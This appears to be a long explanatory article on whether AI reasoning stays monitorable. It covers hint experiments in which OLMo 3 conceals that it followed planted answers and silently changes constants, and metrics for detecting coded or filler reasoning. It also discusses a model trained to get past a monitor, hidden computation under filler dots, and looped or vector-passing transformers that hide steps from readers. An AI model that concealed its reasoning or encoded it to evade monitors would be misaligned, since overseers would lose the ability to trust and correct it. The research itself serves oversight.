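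Ordinary training can change the habit too. Dhoot and colleagues followed OLMo 3 32B, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training, on 100 questions with a simple hint:

| Stage | Followed the hint | Concealed it when following |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 11% | 78% |
| Imitating example answers | 19% | 43% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 15% | 57% |
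| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 10% | 51% |

The first row is weak evidence of concealment, because most of the texts counted as "concealing" were repetitive rambling. After the second stage, the model often worked out the right answer, noted that the metadata disagreed, and openly switched to the metadata's answer. After the third, it more often presented the planted answer as its own result. In a post about the experiment, Dhoot describes the model changing constants or dropping minus signs without saying so until the calculation produced the hinted answer. Further training made the model follow hints less but did not significantly change how often it concealed them. The experiment covered one family of models and one kind of hint, so other training methods may have different effects.

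Korbak and colleagues warned that both necessity and propensity could weaken, and recent evidence from OpenAI suggests the same. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve what models can do without written reasoning, which reduces necessity. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what its reasoning contains, which makes propensity less reliable. These two abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but based on them OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

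### Removing, rewording and replacing the reasoning

A hint experiment works only where researchers have planted a hint. A more general test is to change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut short, inserted mistakes into and rephrased the reasoning of Claude models, and found that the effect on the answer varied widely across tasks.

In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) turned three such changes into scores. Let p be the probability of the model's answer after its original reasoning, and p' the probability of the same answer after the change.

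score = (log p − log p') / −(log p + log p')

The necessity test removes the reasoning. The substantivity test replaces the reasoning with an equally long text about an unrelated task. The paraphrasability test has another model reword the reasoning, and the sign of this score is reversed, so a negative value means the rewording did damage.

Suppose p, the probability of the answer with the reasoning, is 0.9. If the probability drops to 0.1 without the reasoning, necessity is 0.91. If it stays at 0.9, necessity is 0, and the reasoning made no difference to this answer. The formula exaggerates small changes when the model is very confident. A drop from 0.99 to 0.95 scores 0.67, although the model would almost always give the same answer.

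The three scores together should distinguish between different faults:

| Kind of reasoning | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | positive | near 0 | positive |
| Written in a code | positive | negative | positive |
| Filler, while the model computes silently | positive | near 0 | near 0 |
| Justification of an answer it already has | near 0 | no clear prediction | no clear prediction |

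Filler can have positive necessity because the extra tokens give the model more positions to compute in, even if their content is irrelevant. Rewording breaks a code because the information is in the choice of words, not in their ordinary meaning.

To test the scores, Liu and colleagues trained these faults into copies of OLMo 3 7B. The tasks were counting the swaps needed to make a string of ones and zeros alternate, calculating dates, and finding the largest island on a grid. One copy learned to use a codebook to replace numbers and key terms in its reasoning with other words. Another learned to write about a different task before giving the right answer, such as discussing calendars when the question was about ones and zeros. A third always received the correct answer in the prompt and learned to write reasoning that led to it.

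On all three tasks, the score meant to detect each fault moved away from the healthy model's score during training: necessity for justifications, paraphrasability for code, and substantivity for filler. The signals developed at different speeds. On the island task, the sign of a code was clearest early in training and then faded, so a developer who checked only the finished model might have missed it. The copies that used code or filler also had trouble staying accurate, which may explain some scores that didn't fit the prediction.

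These are easy cases. The third copy still had the answer in its prompt when the researchers removed the reasoning, so the fall in necessity was unsurprising. A fault that arises by accident may be partial, with some sentences affecting the answer and others not. Removing or replacing the reasoning also gives a model input of a kind it rarely saw in training, and its answer may change for that reason alone. Liu and colleagues therefore compare each altered model with the original and caution that good scores don't prove that the reasoning is faithful.

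Knowing whether a model needs to write out its reasoning helps to interpret the hint experiments. After the second stage of training, OLMo 3 32B followed simple hints more often when it had to answer immediately (30 percentage points above its rate without a hint) than when it could reason first (19 points above). So it didn't need to write anything out to follow the hint, and writing seems to have helped it notice that the hinted answer was wrong.

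### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Developers who want more informative reasoning could reward a model whenever a monitor finds its reasoning acceptable, but that may teach the model to write acceptable text and misbehave anyway. In October 2026, Anwar, Bakker and two colleagues proposed an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning that is informative about the model's own output (Bakker and Anwar, 2026, *Monitorability Is Trainable*). This stage uses neither a monitor nor labelled examples of bad behaviour.

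They measure this by mutual information, the average number of bits by which reading the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output. If a coding model cheats on half of its tasks, a supervisor who hasn't read anything yet has one bit of uncertainty about whether it cheated on a given task. Reading the reasoning removes the whole bit if the model always mentions a plan to cheat when it has one, but removes none of it if the model writes the same reassuring text in both cases, however sensible that text sounds.

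The researchers tried the method on three models with damaged reasoning. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another to get past a monitor, and the third had trained on artificial documents that made its reasoning less open. Monitorability improved in all three. In models without such damage, the training made unsafe responses easier for monitors to predict and the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

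The reward doesn't guarantee that people can read the result. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* shows that some mutual information between reasoning and output is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, because the monitor must also be able to extract it. A model that began every plan to cheat with "certainly" and every honest plan with "sure" would supply the full bit only to someone who knew the code. Rewording the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes would reveal this code only if the model relied on those words.

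## How much a model can do with no written steps

Some models answer more questions correctly with filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. Unlike the words in coded reasoning, the dots carry no information.

Each dot adds a column to the grid of positions and layers, so 100 dots give a 60-layer transformer 6,000 more layer computations. But each new column starts from the same dot embedding, whatever the model has just computed, so the longest chain of dependent steps still passes through only 60 layers. Filler therefore adds parallel computation but hardly any opaque serial depth.

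In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced the written reasoning of commercial models with dots and found no benefit. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) then showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a transformer can learn to use such dots. They trained small networks on 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A list of 12 numbers contains 220 groups of three, and a network can check them all at the same time because no sum depends on another. The networks learned to do this with dots, but only when their training included worked solutions that also split into parallel parts. Goyal and colleagues (2024) found that a special "pause" token helped models that had seen it throughout pretraining, but adding it only during fine-tuning gave mixed results.

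### Dots between the question and the answer

More recent models benefit from filler without any such training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, cite a test in which 300 counting tokens ("1 2 3 …") raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18 to 34 percent. They ran their own tests on two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, neither of which had been trained with reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning. The table gives their accuracy with and without filler.

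| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | the age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two facts | the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| A letter of a name | the last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Equations | ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

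Dots, numbers and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, while scrambled sequences helped less. Longer filler helped more at first, but the gains levelled off and then shrank. Filler placed before the question had no effect, as expected, since those positions have no access to later text.

Filler helped Qwen 3 480B, a model of similar size, only slightly on the letter task and not at all on addition. Even where filler helps on average, it can make individual answers worse. On the two-fact sums, counting filler corrected 135 of DeepSeek's 1,500 answers, but the net gain was small, so other answers must have gone from right to wrong.

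A model can also write its own filler. Kimi K2.5, which does have training in written reasoning, was given some examples and told not to reason in words. It produced the filler in 71 percent of attempts, and in those attempts counting to 25 raised its accuracy on the equations from 28.7 to 45.8 percent.

Filler improves results on the equations even though the steps have to happen in order. In the example, the model has to get from 51 to 102, 81, 243 and then 164. This chain is short enough to fit into the layers of a single column, and the logit lens shows DeepSeek working through the steps in order at the answer position when there is no filler. With 25 dots, the steps appear in the same order of layers but are spread over many positions. The dots seem to make a short chain more reliable without making room for a longer one. When DeepSeek writes out its reasoning, each value appears just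 before the model writes it. Brauer and colleagues caution that this comparison comes from averaged pictures of one task.

### The numbers under the dots

Brauer and colleagues also looked for the intermediate values at the dots. Suppose the two facts are 77 and 35, the atomic numbers of iridium and bromine. The first number typically appeared in the logit lens at the first few dots, the second at later ones, and the sum, 112, in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum was missing. In those cases DeepSeek had recalled the facts but failed to add them, which can't be determined from the output alone.

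To check that the model uses these values, the researchers patched the KV cache. They took 500 pairs of one-fact questions with the same added number but different facts, and copied the cache entries at the 100 dots from one question's run into the other's. The answer to the source question rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's possible output tokens, and the model gave it as the answer in 13 percent of cases. The effect is partial, perhaps because the model can still read the original question directly.

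For the two-fact sums, copying only the 12 positions where the first number was easiest to read had 93 percent of the effect of copying the whole region, while copying the other 41 positions had very little effect. A general disturbance to the cache would not depend on position in this way.

These experiments started from known intermediate values. A supervisor wouldn't have those, so Brauer and colleagues built a procedure that needs neither labels nor training:

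1. Apply the logit lens at every dot in the second half of the layers.
2. Subtract each token's average probability across all the examples, which removes tokens that always show up.
3. Add up the remaining scores over layers and positions, and keep the top 50 tokens.
4. Give the list, without the question or the answer, to another language model and ask what the first model was thinking about.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the right values were among its top two guesses in 82 to 94 percent of examples. Without a judge, they were among the top two tokens in 35 to 85 percent.

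A judge could score well by guessing what such tasks usually involve. On DeepSeek's two-fact sums, replacing the true numbers in the list with random ones cut the judge's success from 82 to 39 percent, so the judge depended heavily on the list. Removing everything except numbers cut it to 36 percent, apparently because the judge relied on fragments of element names to decide which numbers belonged together. On the equations, where the variable names are nonsense, the success rate was 82 percent and the judge added almost nothing to it.

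The results cover only questions the model answered correctly, and every hidden value was a number or a name. A goal or an intention to deceive might not correspond to any single token. Nobody had trained these models to hide their computation, either. The procedure is still useful evidence that a supervisor with access to the hidden states can sometimes recover information the model didn't write out, but a supervisor who uses Claude, Gemini or GPT from outside doesn't have that access.

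### Minutes of human work in one pass

The accuracies above depend on how hard the questions are, so researchers use the no-CoT time horizon to compare models on one scale. This is the time a person would need to do tasks that the model gets right half the time when it must answer immediately. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, developed the method and first applied it to long tasks that models did with reasoning and tools.

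Researchers collect questions with human completion times and fit an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures. In its simplest form, the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

In this formula, t is the human time, h is the time horizon and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The success rate is 50 percent when t = h. With h = 18.7 minutes and s = 0.554, the formula gives a success rate of 80 percent for a task of a minute and a half and 26 percent for a two-hour task. Because the curve is so shallow, the horizon is a poor guide to success on any particular task.

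In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes on fairly easy maths problems with no written steps, and that the horizon had a doubling time of nine months. He got the human times by asking Opus 4.5 itself how long a typical participant in the AIME, an American school maths contest, would need for each problem.

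*Think Fast*, a 2026 paper, used a wider range of benchmarks, covering maths, puzzles, coding, strategy and sabotage detection. It estimated GPT-5.5's horizon at 3.0 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. It forecast that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra on the same tasks in September 2026 and estimated its time horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The post also cites an estimate of 30 minutes from the UK AI Security Institute, based only on maths. Greenblatt's trend predicted about 7 minutes by then. If the estimates are right, the forecast for 2028 came true about two years early, and the one for the end of the decade may already have come true.

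Astra's figure, though, depends on assumed scores for benchmarks that don't exist. The model scored at least 98 percent on 10 of the 37 real benchmarks, and the suite had too few long tasks that it would fail. A curve fitted to the 31 short-answer benchmarks alone gives an estimate of 2.5 hours, with no upper limit on the uncertainty. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the estimate to 18.7 minutes and produced the curve in the example above. Changing the number and length of the imaginary tasks gave estimates between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly solved gave 9.2 minutes, which is probably an underestimate.

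The accuracies behind these figures need no imaginary tasks, and they leave little doubt that Astra can do more in one go than GPT-5.5:

| Benchmark, answered at once | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder visual puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Chained lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
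| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with an average gain of 19.5 percentage points. Its system prompt, unlike the other models', told it to answer from immediate recall and to give the answer as its first token. Some of the gain might come from that prompt, but a prompt alone is unlikely to take a model from 1 to 55 percent.

### Layers, parameters and perplexity

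*Think Fast* also fitted the horizon against size for 35 open-weight models. Doubling the horizon took about 4.2 times as many parameters, or 1.3 times as many layers. Taken literally, these fits imply that doubling the parameters multiplies the horizon by 1.4 and doubling the layers multiplies it by 6.2.

Bigger models usually have more layers, so the two figures could largely describe the same trend. If depth grows with roughly the fourth root of the parameter count, as Sheffield and colleagues found for active parameters, a model with 4.2 times the parameters has about 1.4 times the layers. It would fit the theory if layers mattered most, since they limit how many dependent steps fit into one pass, but the figures don't show that a developer could double the horizon by adding 30 percent more layers and changing nothing else.

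Parameters and layers are secret for most commercial models, but another quantity says more about how well pretraining went. That quantity is perplexity, the measure of uncertainty that Khandelwal and colleagues used to test LSTMs:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss that pretraining reduces.

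OpenAI linked better pretraining, measured by the perplexity of the base model (the model straight after pretraining), to stronger no-CoT reasoning. This link isn't surprising, because pretraining scores a model on its prediction for each token after a single pass. When a textbook gives the result of a calculation without the working, a model predicts that result better if it can do the calculation without writing out the steps.

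In the December 2026 post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover describes the correlation between a base model's perplexity and the finished model's no-CoT ability as strong, and urges all the leading companies to publish theirs. According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, the evidence includes a check on 25 open-weight models, and the post estimates a horizon of 25 minutes, with a range from 15 to 50, for an internal OpenAI model.

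Perplexity doesn't fully explain no-CoT ability. According to the same summary, GPT-6 Astra scored about 6.6 standard deviations above the line fitted to earlier models on one benchmark, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 8 above it on another. OpenAI's own fit includes Astra, which makes the model look closer to the trend. Astra may exceed the trend because it reportedly runs its layers more than once per token, though Raschka points out in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* that OpenAI has not confirmed this. If architecture can add to no-CoT ability in this way, an agreement among companies to limit perplexity would slow the growth of that ability but not stop it.

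OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress and published the company's scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the scores differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, but improve greatly from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. This suggests that much of the growth in what OpenAI's models can do without written steps is recent. But scores also depend on the test text and on how a model splits text into tokens, so they are difficult to compare across companies.

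### What the time horizon leaves out

A model may answer at once because it has memorised the answer. If a problem might take a person ten minutes but its solution was in the model's training data, the horizon would still count the answer as ten minutes of silent reasoning. Memorisation can't explain all of Astra's results. Astra got 97 percent right at once on GSM1k, a set of new school maths problems that people wrote to resemble an older set that models might have memorised. Knowledge and reasoning are much harder to separate on science questions such as those in GPQA, where Astra scored 89 percent.

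Human time is also an awkward measure of how much reasoning a task takes. Astra's longest well-measured horizon, 2.6 hours, was for spotting sabotage in a record of an agent's actions. People probably spend much of their time on such a task reading, which a transformer does in parallel. On KenKen puzzles, where each deduction depends on earlier ones, Astra's horizon was 15 seconds. Because these horizons differ by a factor of 600, an average across tasks depends heavily on which tasks are in the suite.

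Other problems make models look weaker than they are. A model told to answer immediately may not do as well as it can. When the researchers gave Astra 500 counting tokens first, its accuracy on competition maths rose by 12 percentage points, but ten counting tokens lowered its accuracy on a set of numerical strategy questions by 14 points. Some models also reason in writing when told not to. For Claude models, the December post counted every such answer as wrong, according to Barlark, and left out models that did this more than 10 percent of the time.

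A horizon measured on short puzzles is harder to interpret for an agent that works for hours. Most of the benchmarks require a single short answer. A score of 20 minutes on them doesn't show that a model could silently plan 20 minutes of sabotage, which would involve choosing among many possible actions and predicting how people might react. But an agent doesn't have to fit a whole plan into one pass. It reads the results of its actions as new text, and at every token it can extend its reasoning a little, using what it stored in the cache earlier.

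### Four rotations, with and without words

Written reasoning can still matter a great deal for tasks made of many dependent steps. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on tracking an object that can be in any of 60 orientations. The prompt gave the starting orientation, the rotations to apply, and a table showing the result of every rotation from every orientation. The model only had to follow the table and name the final orientation. In some runs, the researchers let the model finish its chain of thought, then replaced it with filler of the same length before asking for the answer.

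| Rotations | Qwen3-32B with its chain of thought | With filler, or answering at once |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62% | at most 3% |
| 8 | 29% | at most 3% |
| 12 | 7.5% | at most 3% |

Guessing would give 1.7 percent. The filler was as long as the reasoning it replaced, so the model had as many positions to compute in, and all the improvement came from the content of the reasoning. A chain of thought began to help only at 512 tokens.

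This is the same kind of problem as the shell game with five cups, which a fixed-depth transformer probably can't solve for every number of moves. But that limit can't explain a failure after four rotations, because a 32-billion-parameter model should easily have enough layers to track that many. The models also did as badly on two variants that shallow circuits can solve, including one where the order of the moves doesn't matter. They evidently hadn't learned to do this kind of tracking without writing out the steps, even if their architecture allows it.

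Larger models of that period had a similar limit on an easier task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many values a model could look up and add before its accuracy fell below 80 percent. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six values, and written reasoning raised the number considerably.

Astra can do more without written steps than earlier models could. It made no mistakes on chains of up to ten lookups, in which each result is the key for the next lookup. But when it had to answer immediately, it solved only 20 percent of the suite's hash problems and 31 percent of the Sudoku puzzles.

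## Transformers that loop or pass vectors forward instead of words

Writing words lets a transformer chain more dependent steps than it has layers, but it can also do this without words. A looped transformer sends a token's hidden state through the same layers again before predicting the next token. Other transformers feed the final hidden state at one position into the first layer at the next position, either in place of a word or alongside one.

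A looped transformer reuses its weights, as an LSTM does. Raschka points out that it reuses them on a single word, so the state moves up through the layers instead of on to the next word. Attention still carries information between words. Vector feedback passes a state from word to word, like an LSTM, but takes it from the top of the stack back to the bottom. It overwrites nothing, because the results from earlier positions stay in the KV cache.

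### The same layers again

The Universal Transformer of 2018 applies one transformer layer over and over. If f is the repeated part and h the hidden states, then

h^(r) = f(h^(r−1))

and the model predicts the next token from the state after the last loop. The number of loops can vary from token to token. After each loop, a small trained function gives every position a halting probability, and a position stops once its probabilities add up to more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9 and probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, a token stops after its third loop, since the running total goes from 0.7 to 1.2. A maximum count stops any token that would otherwise go on for too long.

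Later models repeat a whole stack of layers:

| Model | Layers that repeat | Passes | Layer runs per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B (2026) | all 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro 2.6B (2025) | all 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Mixture-of-Recursions (2025) | a middle stack | varies by token | varies |
| Geiping and colleagues' 3.5B model (2025) | the middle 4 of 8 | 32, for example | 132 |

Nanbeige4.2-3B is a small open looped model from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin. According to its technical report, *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), further passes added little, slowed training and made it less stable. Training the looped model from scratch also worked much better than converting a model that had already been trained. Nanbeige4.2-3B scored 92.7 percent on the GSM8K maths problems, compared with 85.9 percent for the earlier Nanbeige4-3B, but its developers had also changed the training data, so the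 improvement can't be credited to looping alone.

ByteDance's Ouro has a learned exit gate that selects which pass supplies the output. Raschka notes that the released code runs all four passes before choosing, so an early exit saves no computation there. In Mixture-of-Recursions, a small router sets each token's number of passes based on its hidden state. Because the hidden state depends on context, the same word can get one pass in one sentence and three in another. An ordinary transformer did better at the smallest size tested, but at larger sizes Mixture-of-Recursions matched it and often did better, especially when the training budget was small.

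Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training, so users can run the model with 8, 32 or 64. Each loop receives the output of the first two layers again, so the repeated layers always have access to the original input. The model can also stop early on a token when its next-token probabilities hardly change from one loop to the next. Performance on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday description, levelled off after about eight loops. Performance on GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval improved with more loops, as one would expect of tasks whose steps depend on each other.

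### The bill for a second pass

Looping saves weights but not computation. Running 22 layers twice takes about as much arithmetic as running 44 different ones. The cache doesn't shrink either, because a layer receives a different state on each pass and so produces different keys and values. *LoopKV* (2026) gives the figures for a smaller Ouro model with 24 layers, four passes and 16 key-value heads:

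24 × 4 × 16 × 128 × 2 (a key and a value) × 2 bytes = 786,432 bytes

That is 768 KiB per token for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, more than three times as much as the 60-layer transformer in the earlier example. Half of Ouro's figure comes from its 16 key-value heads per layer instead of 8. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one cache between both passes, which halved the cache but consistently lost part of the improvement, so they kept a separate cache for each pass. *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (2026) adds that, in a simple implementation, the second pass doubles the memory needed to process a prompt. This hardly matters on a large server but can be a severe problem on a laptop.

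Many favourable results for looped models are hard to interpret, because a looped model that beats an ordinary one with the same number of weights has also done more arithmetic. *SMELT* (2026), by researchers from Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, therefore matched looped and ordinary models on arithmetic per token, total weights and cache size. It used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many alternative feedforward parts and sends each token to a few of them. In one pair, the ordinary model had 12 layers, a residual stream of 1,280 numbers and 192 experts per layer. The looped model ran its middle six layers twice. To compensate for the extra runs, the researchers narrowed its residual stream to 1,056 numbers, then raised the number of experts per layer to 288 to restore the lost weights.

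They also varied the number of passes through the middle half:

| Passes | Layer runs | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1.9445 |
| 2 | 18 | 1.9257 |
| 3 | 24 | 1.9385 |
| 4 | 30 | 1.9360 |

A third or fourth pass leaves less computation for width, and the loss from a narrower model evidently outweighs the gain from the extra pass. The researchers trained each version only once, so the small difference between three and four passes means little.

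They then scaled the two-pass design up to 54 billion parameters. Their fitted curves imply that it reaches the same loss with 6.8 to 10 percent less training compute at one budget and 14.7 to 18 percent less at a budget ten times larger. The margins of error are wide (1 to 22 percent for the 10 percent figure), but the looped model had the lower loss at every size and sparsity tested. In an earlier comparison by Schwethelm and colleagues, looped models did worse. The models in that comparison had no experts and used equal amounts of arithmetic, but the looped ones had fewer weights. There, r passes through a layer were worth about r^0.46 different layers, or 1.4 for two passes. The two results are compatible if the earlier looped models did worse because they had fewer weights.

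### More reasoning from the same facts

Transformers store facts in their weights, and looping adds no weights. Raschka describes *Beyond Parameters*, a 2025 paper that measured memory and reasoning separately. With the number of weights fixed, looping barely changed how much information the models memorised but improved their performance on multi-step maths problems. Looping also helped Zhang and colleagues' transformers combine separate facts in two-hop questions.

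*SMELT* reports a similar but weaker pattern. A model with a lower loss should do better on most tests, so the researchers predicted each looped model's score from its loss and measured how far the actual score exceeded the prediction. The difference averaged 2.3 percentage points on reading comprehension and 0.3 on world knowledge. The estimated saving in training compute also varied, from 14.8 percent for web text to 20.4 percent for code.

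*SMELT* examines the second pass on a bracket-matching task, where the model has to find the right closing symbol among worked examples in the prompt. It reports attention weights for the head whose removal hurt performance most. On the first pass, this head put 60 percent of its weight on the first token of the text, where heads often put weight that isn't needed elsewhere, and 24 percent on the example answers. On the second pass, it put 2 percent on the first token and 85 percent on the answers. This head was chosen for its importance, but across the repeated layers, the two passes attended to largely the same tokens, and the second added a larger update in a similar direction.

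### A vector in place of a word

A looped model still has to reduce its final state to one token before moving on. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed that step for part of the reasoning. Their method, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), works like this:

1. The model reads the question, followed by a marker that opens the silent phase.
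2. It runs a normal forward pass, but the program doesn't convert the final hidden state into a token.
3. The program uses that state as the input vector for the next position, where a token's embedding would normally go.
4. It repeats this a fixed number of times, six in the main experiments.
5. A second marker closes the silent phase, and the model writes its answer in words.

Each vector passed on in this way is called a continuous thought. The model first trains on ordinary written reasoning. The researchers then replace the first written step with one or two continuous thoughts, then the first two steps, and so on until no written steps are left. Training scores only the text that remains, so a continuous thought has to help the model predict that text but doesn't have to match the step it replaced.

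Hao and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using GSM8K and ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles they designed to require search.

| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, blank tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Same stages, nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |

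On GSM8K, Coconut did worse than written reasoning but used about a third as many tokens, and the vectors themselves clearly helped. On ProsQA, it did far better than written reasoning, but so did the last two versions, which had no continuous thoughts. Almost all of this gain came from removing the written steps gradually.

### Several paths at once

Hao and colleagues also made the stronger claim that, on ProsQA, one continuous thought can hold several possible next steps. Each ProsQA puzzle consists of statements such as "every lempus is a …", which link made-up categories in a network, and the model has to find which of two categories Alex belongs to. A written step has to name one category. To see what a continuous thought held, the researchers made the model switch to words after one thought and read the probabilities of the possible next categories. In their example, "lempus" was the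 most probable at 0.33, and three others remained possible. After two thoughts, the most probable category was "rorpus" at 0.87, which follows from one of those three and not from "lempus". They compare this to breadth-first search, which explores all branches one step at a time instead of following one to its end.

If the model searches this way, removing the thoughts should ruin its answers. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) removed them from GPT-2 and three newer small models that they had fine-tuned with Coconut. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. When they read the thoughts with the logit lens, the final answer dominated from the start, whereas in written reasoning the next step dominated at first and the answer only at the end. The fine-tuned models seem to have found the answer in a single pass and then copied it forward.

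Small networks trained from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzles behaved differently. Without its thoughts, a two-layer network's score dropped from 94.5 to 13.8 percent. Its states gave the most probability to the correct next step and substantial probability to the alternatives, as the search account predicts. So a network can learn to hold several paths at once, but fine-tuning a pretrained model on these puzzles didn't produce that. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suspect that pretraining is the reason, because it rewards a model for settling on one token in its last layers. They found the same tendency in Soft Thinking, a training-free method that feeds in a probability-weighted mixture of token embeddings. In the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ, replacing the mixture with its most likely token left the hidden states almost unchanged, but the mixtures were already close to a single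 token, so they contained little information about alternatives to preserve.

In a second test in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped the reasoning between different MMLU questions. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 62.8 to 43.4 percent when it received another question's written reasoning, but stayed at 61 percent with another question's continuous thoughts. The other three models showed the same contrast. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers had fine-tuned the models on logic puzzles, and thoughts that help with those may not help on a general knowledge test.

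Neither test bears on the GSM8K result, where continuous thoughts scored ten percentage points higher than blank tokens. On GSM8K, Hao and colleagues could sometimes decode the first thought into intermediate numbers from the calculation. The evidence that continuous thoughts hold intermediate results is stronger than the evidence that pretrained models use them to search in parallel.

### A vector beside every word

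Coconut is slow to train, because each thought has to wait for the one before, and it leaves a gap in the text. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, kept the words and sent the vector along with them. At every step, the model samples a token as usual, and the next input combines that token's embedding e_t with the previous final state h_(t-1):

input_t = (W_H h_(t-1)) ∘ σ(W_G e_t)

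This is a gate like those in an LSTM, where the new word determines how much of each entry in the old state gets through. The model's vector has 1,536 numbers, or 24,576 bits at 2 bytes each, while a token from the model's vocabulary of 100,352 carries at most 16.6 bits. The two extra matrix multiplications add less than 1 percent to the computation per token.

To avoid training one word at a time, the researchers run the whole text through the model as usual, shift all the final states one position to the right, combine them with the words, and run the whole text again. They use a single pass for most of training. When they trained with only one- and two-pass batches, the feedback became unstable if it ran for longer than it had in training. Using three passes for 3 percent of the batches kept it stable.

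The largest models had a billion parameters and trained on 400 billion tokens. After instruction tuning, which uses examples to teach a model to follow requests, one of them scored 71.0 percent on GSM8K with feedback switched on. An ordinary transformer trained on the same number of tokens scored 68.4 percent, and one trained on a trillion scored 70.1 percent. Training the feedback model took 28 percent more computation than training the ordinary transformer on 400 billion tokens.

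Before instruction tuning, feedback also tended to shorten the written reasoning on maths problems, at equal or better accuracy, as one would expect if the vector carries some results that the model would otherwise have to write down. Wang and colleagues report that the effect was "less pronounced" after instruction tuning, and Raschka describes it as gone. This is probably because the model learned to copy the style of its tuning examples, which came from ordinary transformers that write out everything they need. Reinforcement learning on the model's own text might bring the shorter reasoning back, but Wang and colleagues haven't tried it. No one has tested whether the shorter reasoning was less faithful.

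### Doubling depth and multiplying it

The 60-layer transformer from earlier has an opaque serial depth of 5,160. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research multiply the depth of a pass by the number of loops for a looped model, and by the number of steps for a model that feeds vectors forward. Applied to the same 60 layers, this gives roughly:

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| One pass | 5,160 |
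| Middle half twice, as in *SMELT* | 7,740 |
| All layers twice, as in Nanbeige | 10,320 |
| All layers four times, as in Ouro | 20,640 |
| Six continuous thoughts, as in Coconut | 31,000 |
| Vector feedback over 1,000 written tokens | 5.2 million |

Running a model's layers a second time doubles its depth at once, a change that takes years in ordinary models. Sixty layers run twice, for example, are as deep as 120 ordinary layers. But a looped model isn't necessarily deep. Nanbeige has 44 layer runs in total, fewer than the 60 in a single pass through the example model.

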